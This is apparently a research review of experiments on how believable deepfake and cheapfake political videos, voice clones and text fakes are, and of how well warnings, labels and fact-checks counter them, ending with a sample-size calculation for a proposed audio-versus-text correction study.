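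Three experiments have presented the same false story to different people as text, audio or video. S. Shyam Sundar of Pennsylvania State University and colleagues used false stories on a messaging app, and Mimikama's *Fake news as video* gives the results. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) used invented scandals about the US senator Elizabeth Warren, and *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025) used ones about two Irish politicians.

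| Story | Outcome | Text | Audio | Video | Audio minus text, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False stories on a messaging app | Believed the story | 33% | 48% | 58% | 15 (−2 to 32) |
| Warren scandals | Thought it more likely real than not | 42% | 44% | 42% | 2 (−2 to 6) |
| Irish scandals | Remembered the invented event | 6% | 14% | 14% (free tools), 25% (paid tool) | 8 (0 to 16) |

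The intervals are approximate and assume that the researchers split participants evenly between versions.

Sundar's results fit the realism heuristic best, but they come from only 180 people in India, or about 60 for each form. The gap between video and text is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between audio and text could be. The videos were cheapfakes rather than deepfakes. They used real footage with a false story attached, or a politician's speech slowed down to make him seem drunk, so viewers had no synthetic flaws to notice. In the audio versions, listeners heard a narrator instead of the person in the story.

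#### The Warren scandals

Barari and colleagues surveyed a far larger sample of 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. A professional Warren impersonator performed several sketches in a kitchen that resembled the one in Warren's campaign videos. The researchers wrote the lines to sound like plausible hot-mic gaffes, then used AI to turn the performances into deepfakes. Participants scrolled through a feed of real political news. For some, the feed also contained one of the scandals as a video, an audio clip or a headline. Others saw the impersonator in a skit presented as such, a real attack advertisement or no extra item.

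Fake text, audio and video deceived people at nearly the same rate, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Each group had about 950 people, so audio is unlikely to be more deceptive than text by much more than six points, at least in this set-up.

An earlier draft of the paper, which Nieman Lab quoted at length, gave somewhat higher rates for the video (47 percent) and audio (48 percent). It also reported that 30 percent of people who saw the skit, which openly showed an impersonator at work, thought it more likely real than not. Some of them may not have been paying attention, and others may have found the scandal believable whoever was acting it out. Either way, much of the "deception" didn't depend on the deepfake.

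The fake video lowered warmth towards Warren by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with seeing no fake. That drop was 2.9 points larger than the drop from text and 2.6 points larger than the drop from audio, but both differences could be due to chance. The video also didn't clearly hurt Warren's standing more than an ordinary attack advertisement did.

In a second experiment, the same people tried to tell real clips from deepfakes in a feed of eight videos. Their accuracy depended heavily on the content of the clip. Only 21 percent recognised a short deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent spotted a fake in which Trump announced his resignation. Party loyalty mainly distorted judgements of the genuine clips. Half of Republicans, but only 20 percent of Democrats, believed that real footage of Barack Obama hinting at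 a post-election deal with the Russian president was genuine.

#### The Irish scandals

To see what an amateur could do, Murphy and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with tools he found online. They gave him no training or special equipment. His fakes showed damaging but plausible stories about Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader.

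The 443 participants, all living in Ireland, first saw a true story about the prime minister, Micheál Martin. They then saw a fake story about either Harris or McDonald, followed by a true story about the other. After each story they said whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote for them. People who saw the fake story about McDonald served as the comparison group for the one about Harris, and vice versa. The researchers waited until the end to ask whether any of the stories seemed false.

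Six percent of those who read the fake as text falsely remembered the event, compared with 14 percent for audio or for video made with free tools, and 25 percent for video made with a paid service. The last figure suggests that quality matters. But if about 110 people saw each version, 6 percent is roughly 7 people and 14 percent is roughly 15.

The effect on voting was less consistent. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the audio fake cut willingness to vote for Harris by 31 percent and the paid-tool video by 23 percent, but Murphy and colleagues' own summary puts the largest fall at 20 percent. None of the fakes about McDonald affected voting. One story per politician isn't enough to show whether the difference came from the stories, the politicians or chance. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than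 simple text.

Once the researchers raised the possibility of fakes, between 76 and 78 percent of participants picked out the false story, but a third also called the true story about Martin fake. The researchers told participants which stories were invented, and when 300 of them returned a week later, Murphy and colleagues found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories. This correction came from the people who made the fakes, so it was more authoritative than almost any a social media user will see.

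### Why the results differ

These three experiments are unusual in testing audio. Only six of the studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed compared deepfakes with any other form of misinformation. In four of them, deepfakes were no better at creating false memories or no more credible than the other forms. In the other two, people rated deepfakes as more credible and vivid than text.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how few stories each researcher uses. Across the 32 speeches in Groh's experiment, the 1,006 participants were better at telling real from fake with audio than with transcripts. But when the team tested each speech separately, audio had a statistically clear advantage for only 9 of them. An experiment using only one of the 32 speeches would most likely have found no difference.

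The quality of the fakes varied as well, and researchers often didn't measure it. Only four of the 20 experiments reviewed by Ching and colleagues tested the deepfake's quality by checking how credible people found it. If nobody believes a fake video, finding that it persuades no better than text is only weak evidence about other fake videos.

Viewers who know the speaker also have more information for judging a video. Americans in 2020 could consider whether Warren would say such a thing, and their answer depended partly on their party. Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers had never heard of John Carter and could judge the confession only by watching it. Fakes of obscure people may therefore persuade more than fakes of famous ones, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

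Memory and belief need to be measured separately, because someone can reject a story and still feel they have come across it before. False memories also don't seem to depend on realistic video. In *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023), 436 people saw deepfake clips of film remakes that don't exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead, and an average of 49 percent remembered the remake. Ching and colleagues note in their review that a plain written description was just as effective at creating false memories.

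### Does audio persuade more than text?

There is no good evidence yet that audio has an advantage. The Warren experiment is by far the most precise comparison, and its results are consistent with an advantage of a few points at most. Sundar's and Murphy's results both lean towards audio, but their intervals are so wide that a five-point advantage would fit all three experiments.

Some smaller studies seem to find a stronger advantage for audio. In *Sounding Trustworthy* (Shakeeb and Conrad, 2025), 150 people rated AI-generated political content and found audio more trustworthy than images or video. The comparison did not include text, so it can't show that a voice persuades more than text does. Participants were also more sceptical of less realistic content, so audio may have rated higher only because poor visuals put people off. This would fit the argument about cues.

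The Warren result also may not carry over to today's fakes, because the audio came from a human impersonator, not a voice clone, and people heard it in a news feed among other stories. Nobody has yet run an experiment of that size comparing a current voice clone with its own transcript, or testing a phone call that seems to come from someone the listener knows. Barrington's listeners often mistook a clone for the real speaker, so a large effect in such experiments wouldn't be surprising, but that is a guess.

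There is better evidence that fake audio is harder to notice than fake video. Without a prompt, Groh's participants voiced suspicion of about one in eight synthetic audio clips, compared with one in three deepfake videos. Someone who hears a cloned voice is therefore less likely to doubt it before a correction arrives.

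## Experiments with warnings, labels and fact-checks on fake video

In most experiments, telling viewers that a video was fake made them less likely to think it was genuine. The results vary much more on other outcomes, such as whether viewers still believe the video's accusation against a politician or would still vote for him.

### A bribe and a burger

Clark and Lewandowsky measured how much a fake still influences viewers who have read a warning. Their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, used the video of John Carter, the fictional local official, confessing to bribery. The video lasts a minute and looks like secret footage from a bar. An actor played the scene, and face-swapping software replaced his face with another actor's. In the control version, noise from the bar's slot machine covers the confession.

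Participants rated Carter's guilt and explained their answer in their own words. The zero point of the scale was labeled "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no usable evidence.

In the video for Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, with 223 people in the United Kingdom, a fictional vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer confesses to her followers that she has eaten meat. AI software generated the whole two-minute video after training on a single three-minute recording of the actor telling an unrelated story. Participants rated whether someone had really seen Palmer eating a burger. The experiment had no control video, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the video still influenced people despite the warning.

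The specific warning helped in both stories. The table shows the share of participants who called the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Carter (second experiment) | Palmer |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Control video | 10.4% | – |

About half of the people who had just read that a video was a deepfake used it to judge the person in it guilty. In the first experiment, warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office than control viewers did (d = 1.02).

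The way Clark and Lewandowsky excluded participants may exaggerate this result. They dropped anyone who couldn't say where Carter had hidden the money, which he reveals in the last seconds of the video, so a viewer who believed the warning and stopped listening would have been excluded. The bias is probably small, because the second experiment ended with 34 warned and 37 unwarned viewers of the deepfake, which doesn't suggest that the warning made many people stop listening.

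### How much of the effect survives

The averages from the second experiment allow a more exact answer. Write W for the average guilt rating after the specific warning, and U and N, as before, for the averages without a warning and without the fake. The share of the fake's influence that survives the warning is

surviving share = (W − N) ÷ (U − N)

With U = 2.14, W = 0.62 and N = −0.29, this gives 0.91 ÷ 2.43, or about 37 percent.

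That figure is imprecise because the remaining 0.91 points is based on only 34 warned viewers and 48 control viewers. Its 95 percent interval is roughly 0.2 to 1.6 points. Even if the 2.43 were exactly right, the surviving share could be anywhere from about a tenth to about two thirds.

The answer also depends on the measure. Applying the same formula to the percentages in the table gives 36.7 ÷ 76.1, or 48 percent. The average falls further than the percentage who thought Carter guilty because many warned viewers who still thought so were less sure of it. The percentage might matter to a newspaper deciding whether to drop a candidate, while the average is closer to a juror's degree of certainty.

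The other two experiments each lack one of the three groups, so these estimates use substitute figures. The first had no unwarned viewers, but it used the same video as the second, whose unwarned viewers averaged 2.14. With that figure, 50 percent of the video's effect survived the warning. The Palmer experiment had no control group. Its warned viewers averaged 1.04, and people who watched the real version of her confession without a warning averaged 2.00. If control viewers would have averaged zero, 52 percent of the effect survived. The share would be higher if their average were slightly below zero, as it was for Carter's control viewers. All these rough estimates put the surviving share between a third and a little over half.

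### Viewers who accepted the warning

Some of the remaining influence might come from viewers who didn't believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the warned viewers who agreed that the video was a deepfake.

| Experiment | Warned viewers who agreed it was fake | Their average guilt rating | Control group | Still relied on the video to judge the person guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
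| Carter, first | 52 | 0.87 | −0.40 | 53.8% |
| Carter, second (either warning) | 47 | 0.43 | −0.29 | 44.7% |
| Palmer | 30 | 0.67 | – | 50.0% |

In the first experiment, people who agreed that the video was fake gave Carter the same average guilt rating as the whole warned group. In the other two experiments, those who agreed gave him somewhat lower ratings, but around half of them still relied on the confession.

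They may not all have been certain. Clark and Lewandowsky grouped the answers "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together, so a person who thought the video was perhaps a deepfake would count as having accepted the warning. Such a person could reasonably give the confession some weight.

It is also unclear how far the warning convinced them. When these viewers explained why they thought the video was fake, most pointed to something in the picture or sound. Only 42 percent mentioned the warning in the first experiment, 43 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people don't fully trust such notices. But unwarned viewers of the Carter deepfake were close to "impossible to say" when asked if it was fake (0.27, against 1.88 after the specific warning), so the warning may have prompted people to look for flaws they would otherwise have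 missed. Either way, a warning on a flawless fake would have to convince viewers who could find nothing wrong with the picture or sound.

The most serious doubt is still that participants may have treated the deepfake as part of the plot, much as viewers of a crime drama judge a character guilty from what the camera shows them. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule it out. They also considered whether participants might have taken the warning for a trick by the experimenters. But the confession also influenced viewers who agreed that the video was fake, and they evidently believed the warning.

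#### People who spot the fake themselves

An older set of experiments avoids the problem of distrusted warnings because viewers got none. In *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, Hughes, Fried and colleagues introduced 2,558 people over seven studies to a stranger called Chris, who said either very nice or very nasty things about himself. Some participants saw or heard genuine recordings. Others got deepfakes in which Chris said the opposite of what he had really said, or entirely synthetic speech in his voice.

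People who saw the nice deepfake video of Chris and people who saw the nasty one gave him ratings more than two standard deviations apart. The gap was 2.18 standard deviations among people who correctly recognised that they had seen a deepfake, and 1.98 among those who had also known beforehand that deepfakes exist. Participants knew nothing else about Chris, so anyone who fully discounted the fake would have rated him the same whichever version they saw.

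These gaps are very large, but they may understate how much detection helps. The researchers asked whether the recording was genuine after explaining what deepfakes are, and apparently after participants had rated Chris. Some participants could therefore have detected the fake only after hearing about deepfakes, too late for it to affect their ratings.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports three preregistered experiments on a related question, how visible flaws in a synthetic face or voice affect viewers. The flaws made a video less credible, but people learned about as much from it. Learning what a video says isn't the same as believing it, but a viewer who doubts a confession will still remember what the man confessed to and could judge him by it.

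### Discrediting the witness as well

Spearing and colleagues tested whether a warning works better with additional support. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom, using the fake testimony about a hit-and-run. Participants first read a briefing of about 400 words, with statements from a witness, the victim's family and Christian Whittaker, a local politician who promises that the culprit will be punished. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a community podcast who claims to have seen Whittaker at the wheel. The control group read only the briefing. Before the video, some participants read that it had "been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore probably false.

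In the first experiment, the woman spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Earlier research had found that listeners tend to trust foreign accents less, so the team expected the Indian-accented witness to persuade fewer people and make the warning more effective. Instead, participants thought Whittaker somewhat guiltier after the Indian-accented video and were less likely to think it was fake. The warning worked about equally well for both accents.

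Spearing and colleagues suspect that British listeners noticed oddities in a synthetic version of their own accent but missed them in a less familiar one. Among unwarned viewers, those who doubted the British-accented video tended to think Whittaker less guilty (a correlation of −.24). For the Indian-accented video, the correlation was weaker (−.10) and could be due to chance. If the explanation is right, fakes will be harder to spot in communities that rarely hear the speaker's accent. The evidence is tentative because the team looked for the correlations only after seeing the unexpected result.

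The second experiment was blunter, with a voice-over introducing the same British-accented woman as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Both the warning and discrediting the witness worked, but discrediting her accounted for more of the variation in guilt ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.103, against 0.060 for the warning).

The effects of the warning and the bad reference were not additive, though. The warning had a clear effect on people who had met the respected doctor (0.064) and a much smaller one on people who had met the fraudster (0.010). Together, the warning and the bad reference removed only about half of the influence that the doctor's unlabelled testimony had. This pattern would make sense if both remedies act on the same part of the belief. The warning would then have less to remove in people who already distrust the witness,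 and another part of the belief would survive both remedies. On the mental-model account, that part would remain because the accident is still unexplained.

Citing the woman's convictions is an odd way to correct a deepfake, because she never accused anyone and her record has no bearing on whether Whittaker was driving. Spearing and colleagues don't recommend the method, partly because it would smear people who had already been shown saying things they never said.

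Participants who read the warning also rated the voice-over as less reliable, especially when it praised the witness. A warning on a clip may therefore make viewers somewhat suspicious of an honest journalist who adds background to it.

The warning about Carter did better than this on its own. Several differences could explain why. Its wording was certain, while the hit-and-run warning was hedged. Carter's viewers had only the crime in the video to explain, while the hit-and-run participants also had an accident to explain. Carter's experiments were also far smaller, and the range of uncertainty around their result easily includes 50 percent.

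### Fact-checks on a scandal and on an out-of-character speech

Unlike a one-line warning, a fact-check gives viewers reasons. Two recent experiments reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether fact-checks repair a politician's reputation.

In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested 2,085 people with fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The fakes were text only, cheapfake videos or deepfakes. The videos badly damaged people's attitudes and emotions toward the politician and their intention to vote for them, but the text did not. Cheapfakes and deepfakes did equal harm. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

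Dan found that video did harm when text didn't, whereas in the Warren and Irish scandals text did roughly as well as video on most measures. Her result on fact-checks is more impressive because the damage they repaired was large.

Deepfakes can damage politicians' reputations even when viewers know the videos are fake, according to a study by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues, *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). The team surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021, according to Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who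 broke into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extremist speech against immigrants.

Most viewers weren't fooled by the deepfakes, which they found far less believable than the genuine speeches. A fact-check straight after the video lowered belief further. Viewers' opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell, most of all among people who had liked them, and the fact-check did not restore them. By the end of the week, opinions had mostly recovered on their own.

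| | Dan | Pelosi and Buma |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,085 | More than 3,000 |
| Content of the fakes | Sex, corruption or prejudice scandal | Extreme speech at odds with the politician's known views |
| Forms | Text, cheapfake video, deepfake video | Deepfake video, compared with a genuine speech |
| Effect of the fact-check on belief in the video | – | Lowered it |
| Effect of the fact-check on the politician's reputation | Reduced or eliminated the damage | None |

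The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the fakes did their damage in different ways. A bribery video hurts a politician because viewers think the bribe may have happened, so evidence that it didn't should undo much of the harm. Pelosi's ratings fell among people who already doubted she had said what the video showed. If belief wasn't causing the damage, lowering belief would do little to repair it. The experiment that von Sikorski and Hameleers described, in which the least plausible deepfakes hurt the politician most, also fits this explanation.

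The fact-checks may also have addressed different questions. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, they refuted the statements in the videos point by point, according to Petrova. Readers of such a rebuttal learn why it's wrong to claim that Americans must fight to win back their country, but Pelosi needs them to learn that she never made the claim. Rebutting the content could even prolong the association between her name and the extremist statement. On this reading, the fact-checks lacked a plain statement of what the politician really thinks.

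The comparison group watched a genuine speech, which may have raised Pelosi's ratings, especially among her supporters. Some of the apparent damage from the fake video could therefore be the lack of that boost, which no fact-check could provide. Without a group that watched nothing, it is hard to know how far opinions fell from where they had started.

Sample size matters too, even with 3,000 people, because Hameleers and his colleagues divided them between two countries and across conditions that included a real or fake speech, a fact-check, a media literacy warning and repeated viewing. The harm was modest and faded within days, so repairing part of it would be a small effect and harder to detect. They also used only one fake per country. Dan spread her participants over several messages, so her result depends less on the peculiarities of any one.

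The week-long follow-up still suggests that a reputation can recover by itself after one strange video. That recovery could come too late if the video appeared two days before an election, and seeing the video twice did more damage among American participants. Neither Carter nor Whittaker questioned participants again a week later, so the suspicion that remained after those warnings might also have faded.

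Dan's experiment is a better guide to plausible, well-made fake scandals than the experiments with the Pelosi and Buma videos, which had small visual glitches and actors' voices, and whose content gave viewers good reason for doubt. Still, her result seems at odds with the suspicion that remained of Carter, who also faced a corruption scandal. His viewers got only a notice before the video, while hers got a fact-check. The difference would fit Costello, Pennycook and Rand's finding that most of the effect comes from giving reasons. It would also fit a point that Spearing and colleagues raise about earlier research, in which corrections often completely repaired people's general impression of a person. A voter's attitude is a general impression, whereas whether Whittaker was driving is a question about one event.

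Studies that measure only belief can easily miss these differences. Judged by belief alone, for example, the fact-check on Pelosi was a success. In *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) argue that research on forewarning and debunking has focused too much on whether people think misinformation is accurate and too little on their attitudes and behaviour.

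### Labels on posts

Social media users usually see a short label instead of a full-screen warning or a complete fact-check. Clark and Lewandowsky note that the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. They think their results show that disclosure isn't enough and that regulators should also consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes.

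#### Do people remember the label?

In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), 204 people watched clips of Joe Biden with labels that identified each one as real or as a deepfake. Later they had to remember which was which. They got 93.8 percent of the deepfakes right and 84.2 percent of the real clips. In the discernment measure used for the detection tests, that is 93.8 − 15.8, or 78, far above the 28.6 that viewers managed without labels on current fakes. (The comparison is loose, since one test was about memory and the other about perception.)

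Forgetting the label isn't much of a problem in the short run, but people remembered real clips as fake about two and a half times as often as they remembered fakes as real. Republicans and people with a low opinion of Biden did better overall, a result that also appears in the title of the journal version, *Deepfake Label Recall* (2025). This is a little surprising, because one might expect Biden's opponents to remember his fake gaffes as real.

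None of this shows that people give less weight to a video they remember as fake. The people who judged Carter could say that his video was a deepfake and still hold it against him.

#### What should the label say?

The wording of a label matters, according to an experiment on still images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label. Others had labels that described how the image was made, warned that it could mislead people, or did both. Participants said whether they would engage with the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

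| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" (first experiment) | −0.14 |
| "False" (first experiment) | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" (first experiment) | −0.27 |
| AI-generated and could mislead (second experiment) | −0.34 |

Every label lowered belief, and those that called the content false or manipulated tended to lower it more than the plain "AI-generated" label. The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. The first experiment's other labels, which didn't mention AI, did reduce sharing.

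These effects are much smaller than the warning's effect on Carter's guilt rating, which was about one standard deviation. Part of the gap must come from the setting. A label at the edge of a post competes for attention with the rest of the post, while the Carter warning came before the video in an experiment that was plainly about a video. The images also came from real posts, some about famous people, and participants may have doubted them before they saw a label.

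*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier research in which participants took "AI-generated" to describe how content was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone wanted to mislead them. This would explain why an AI label alone does so little to discourage sharing. Plenty of AI-generated content is harmless, so users may see no reason not to share it.

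Fewer experiments have tested labels on actual deepfake videos. Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026), in *Combating deepfakes*, varied the wording and colour of warning labels for 317 social media users in China. Concrete wording reduced people's engagement with the deepfakes and made them more inclined to check the content. Red labels, unlike white ones, increased that inclination further when the wording was concrete. The experiment measured intentions in a fairly small sample, but it suggests that the weak results for "AI-generated" may be due to that phrase rather than to labels in general.

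#### When labels are missing or wrong

Labels affect how people judge unlabelled posts. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as intended. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. They were using the label to judge whether claims were true, though it only identifies AI-generated images. Since Dan's cheapfakes did as much damage as her deepfakes, a platform that labels only AI content could help someone who slows down real footage to mislead people.

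In *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) tested five remedies on 1,004 people, using a simulated feed of short TikTok videos, Telegram voice messages and posts on X. People rated misinformation as less accurate when it came with a fact-check or with indicators that pointed out the post's suspicious features. Community notes, which other users write, had a smaller effect. None of the five significantly reduced people's willingness to share misinformation, which is consistent with the plain AI label's effect on the images.

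The benefits disappeared for participants who got versions of the remedies with errors, of the kind a system makes when it flags accurate content or misses false content. This is especially worrying for fake video, because most of the automatic detectors that Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues tested on current deepfakes did little better than chance. A platform that relies on such detectors would regularly show users wrong labels, and users who notice may stop paying attention to the correct ones.

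#### Does the form of the fake matter?

Hartwig and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the remedies worked on video, voice messages and text. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, got a similar result from 982 Americans in December 2023. Their mock news articles falsely claimed that a missile had brought down the missing airliner MH370 or that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky had agreed a peace deal. Each story came as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with real video taken out of context.

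The form did not affect how credible people found the MH370 story. They found the Ukraine story more credible as video than as text, perhaps because they had already seen so much real footage of the war that another clip seemed natural. A fact-check made both stories less credible, by about the same amount in all three forms.

Fact-checks worked about equally well across forms, but the experiment could have missed sizable differences. Hameleers and van der Meer divided their participants into nine groups of about 109. By a rough calculation, the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if a fact-check worked about half a standard deviation better on one form than on another. Most of the label effects in this section are smaller than that. The experiment does make it unlikely that video is immune to correction, but it used cheapfakes and still images, so it can't show how well a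 fact-check would work against a deepfake of Zelensky announcing the deal himself.

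## Studies of correcting false audio and of correcting by voice

Most of the warnings and fact-checks described so far dealt with fakes that people could see. Much false audio travels as voice notes, the short recordings people send through messaging apps. False audio may be harder to correct than the same words in writing, because listeners seldom doubt a cloned voice unless prompted and a voice note gives fact-checkers little evidence to work with. But no published experiment appears to have tested this directly by giving some people an audio-only fake and others its transcript, correcting both and comparing the results.

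### Voice notes in Lebanon

WhatsApp users sent about 7 billion voice notes a day in 2022, by the company's own count. El-Masri and colleagues (2022), in *Audio misinformation on WhatsApp*, studied 35 misleading voice notes that circulated in Lebanon between October 2019 and October 2020. During that year, the country went through mass protests, an economic collapse, COVID-19 and the explosion that wrecked much of Beirut. One of the researchers, a Lebanese journalist, gathered 66 notes from public news groups, a private group for journalists and a family group, and fact-checking narrowed them to the 35.

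The notes followed much the same order. The speaker first greeted a friend or a group ("Hi Ahmad, how's the family"), so anyone who received the forwarded note seemed to be overhearing a private conversation. The speaker then gave a reason to be trusted. About half claimed inside knowledge, for instance through relatives working at the United Nations, and the rest spoke as experts or eyewitnesses. The false claim came next and always blamed some group. A third of the speakers asked listeners to pass the message on. The tone was fearful in just over half of the notes, panicked in about a third and angry in a fifth.

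El-Masri and colleagues chose voice notes that had already spread widely and did not collect true notes or written rumours for comparison. The pattern may therefore be common to all dramatic voice notes and may not explain why these ones spread. They also cite an analysis of more than 20,000 voice notes in Brazilian WhatsApp groups, which found that voice notes spread more slowly than text messages.

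As far as anyone knows, the Lebanese speakers were using their own voices. A "fake" label would describe such voice notes poorly, because the recording is genuine and only the claim is false. A forger with a voice clone can imitate a well-known person speaking in the same intimate style, as in the recording that circulated in Slovakia just before its 2023 election. In both cases the speaker seems likely to know the truth, and corrections tend to work less well against credible sources.

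### Obstacles to correcting a voice note

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can open them, which means the company can't identify false recordings and label them as Facebook labels posts. Even if it could, many listeners wouldn't be looking at the screen. In interviews for the Shorenstein Center's *Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers* (2020), a report on India, Pakistan and Nigeria, users described playing long chains of voice messages while they did other things. The app plays the messages one after another, even when the phone is locked.

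Little research exists on written labels for audio. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to act as moderators for a social media platform and detect synthetic speech in clips that were genuine, wholly synthetic or partly synthetic. Some clips came with a text label affirming that they had a trusted origin. The label had no significant overall effect on detection. However, the sample was small and the label was an assurance, not a warning, so the result is only weak evidence about labels that read "this is fake".

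A fact-checker who gets a voice note has little context to check. The Shorenstein Center's interviewees in Nigeria and India forwarded about 50 suspect messages, and only a third linked to any outside source. The most common type was the anonymous rumour, in text or in recordings of up to ten minutes. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* that fact-checkers' methods suit written claims and miss what a speaker conveys through pacing and emotion. A rebuttal of the transcript may not address the alarm in the speaker's voice.

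People can't reliably tell real speech from fake by listening closely. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026), 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech-synthesis systems alongside real speech. They caught 71.2 percent of the fakes but also called 35.9 percent of the real clips fake. Müller's automatic detector did much better, scoring over 94.5 percent in every condition. A detector would help with a clone of a politician's voice, but not with a real recording of someone lying, for example about having an aunt at the ministry.

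The remaining obstacle is social, because someone in the group has to speak up. Most of the Shorenstein Center's interviewees said they would correct only close friends, and some Nigerians said that correcting an older or higher-ranking person went against their customs. *Hidden Virality and the Everyday Burden of Correcting WhatsApp Mis- and Disinformation* (2025) reports interviews with forty WhatsApp users and group administrators in India. Members couldn't report a message anonymously, so anyone who objected had to ask the administrator, typically a senior man, to remove it. Members found this stressful and wanted WhatsApp to do the job. These interviews date from 2019 and early 2020, and they don't measure how often people actually correct others.

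### The nearest experiments

*The Effectiveness of Warnings on Multimodal Disinformation* (Lussier-Daigneault, 2025), a master's thesis from HEC Montréal, comes closest to the missing experiment. It used a real two-minute video by the CO₂ Coalition, an organisation that disputes climate science, in which the narrator argues that the planet needs more carbon dioxide. About 550 people in Canada and the United States watched the video, heard it as audio or read it as an article. Half of each group first saw a notice that the content might be false or misleading. Everyone then rated its credibility from 1 to 7.

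| Form | No warning | Warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.03 | 3.36 | 0.67 |
| Audio | 4.43 | 3.73 | 0.70 |
| Video | 4.29 | 3.84 | 0.45 |

The warning reduced the credibility of the audio about as much as that of the text. But each group had only about 90 people, and a rough 95 percent interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −0.7 to 0.75. Even if the warning were half or twice as effective on audio as on text, the experiment would probably have missed the difference.

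Lussier-Daigneault also asked how likely people were to share the content, comment on it or react to it. The warning lowered the average answer from 3.24 to 2.46 for audio but barely changed it for text (2.88 to 2.85). The variation across the three forms fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). If the variation is real, it suggests that false audio is easier to counter than false text.

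The experiment tested a general notice before the recording, not a correction afterwards, and the narrator was a stranger reading a script. A voice clone gives much stronger apparent evidence that a particular person said something than a transcript of the same words does. The experiment did not test this difference, which is the one most likely to make audio harder to correct.

Other experiments come close but have flaws. Hartwig and colleagues put fact-checks on both voice messages and text and found no significant difference, but the voice messages came from Telegram and the text from X, so the platform differed as well as the form. Murphy and colleagues told everyone at the end which Irish scandals they had invented, so they had no uncorrected listeners for comparison a week later. Tseng, Bi and colleagues (2022) varied the form of both a COVID-19 falsehood and its correction, which is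 nearly the right design. But they used text, images and video rather than audio alone, and split 210 people into nine groups of about 23.

Nobody yet knows whether a false recording is harder to correct than false text. Existing experiments show no sign that it is, but they are too small to rule out a substantial difference, and none of them corrected a cloned voice. There is better reason to think that corrections have trouble reaching the people who heard the recording, because the obstacles in private groups exist regardless of how a correction would affect listeners' beliefs.

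### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment needs at least four groups. Two groups read a transcript, and two hear a cloned voice speak the same words. One reading group and one listening group then get a correction, worded identically. As before, U is the average belief without a correction and C the average with one. The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

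gap = (U − C for text) − (U − C for audio)

A positive gap means that the correction lowered belief in the recording by less than belief in the text.

All four averages are uncertain, and their uncertainties add up. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and n is the number of people in each group, then

standard error of the gap = 2σ ÷ √n

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. For that, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide. Of those, 1.96 are needed to reach the significance threshold, and the other 0.84 ensure that four experiments in five reach it despite the luck of the sample. Solving for n gives

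n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ gap²

If the standard deviation is 1.6 on a 7-point scale, slightly less than Lussier-Daigneault found, and the true gap is 0.3 points, the formula gives about 890 people per group, or nearly 3,600 in total. A 0.3-point gap would matter because it is about half the effect of her warning. Testing whether a correction lowers belief in the text alone by 0.3 points would take only about 900 people in all.

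| People in each group | Smallest gap the experiment can reliably detect | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.27 points | 10% |
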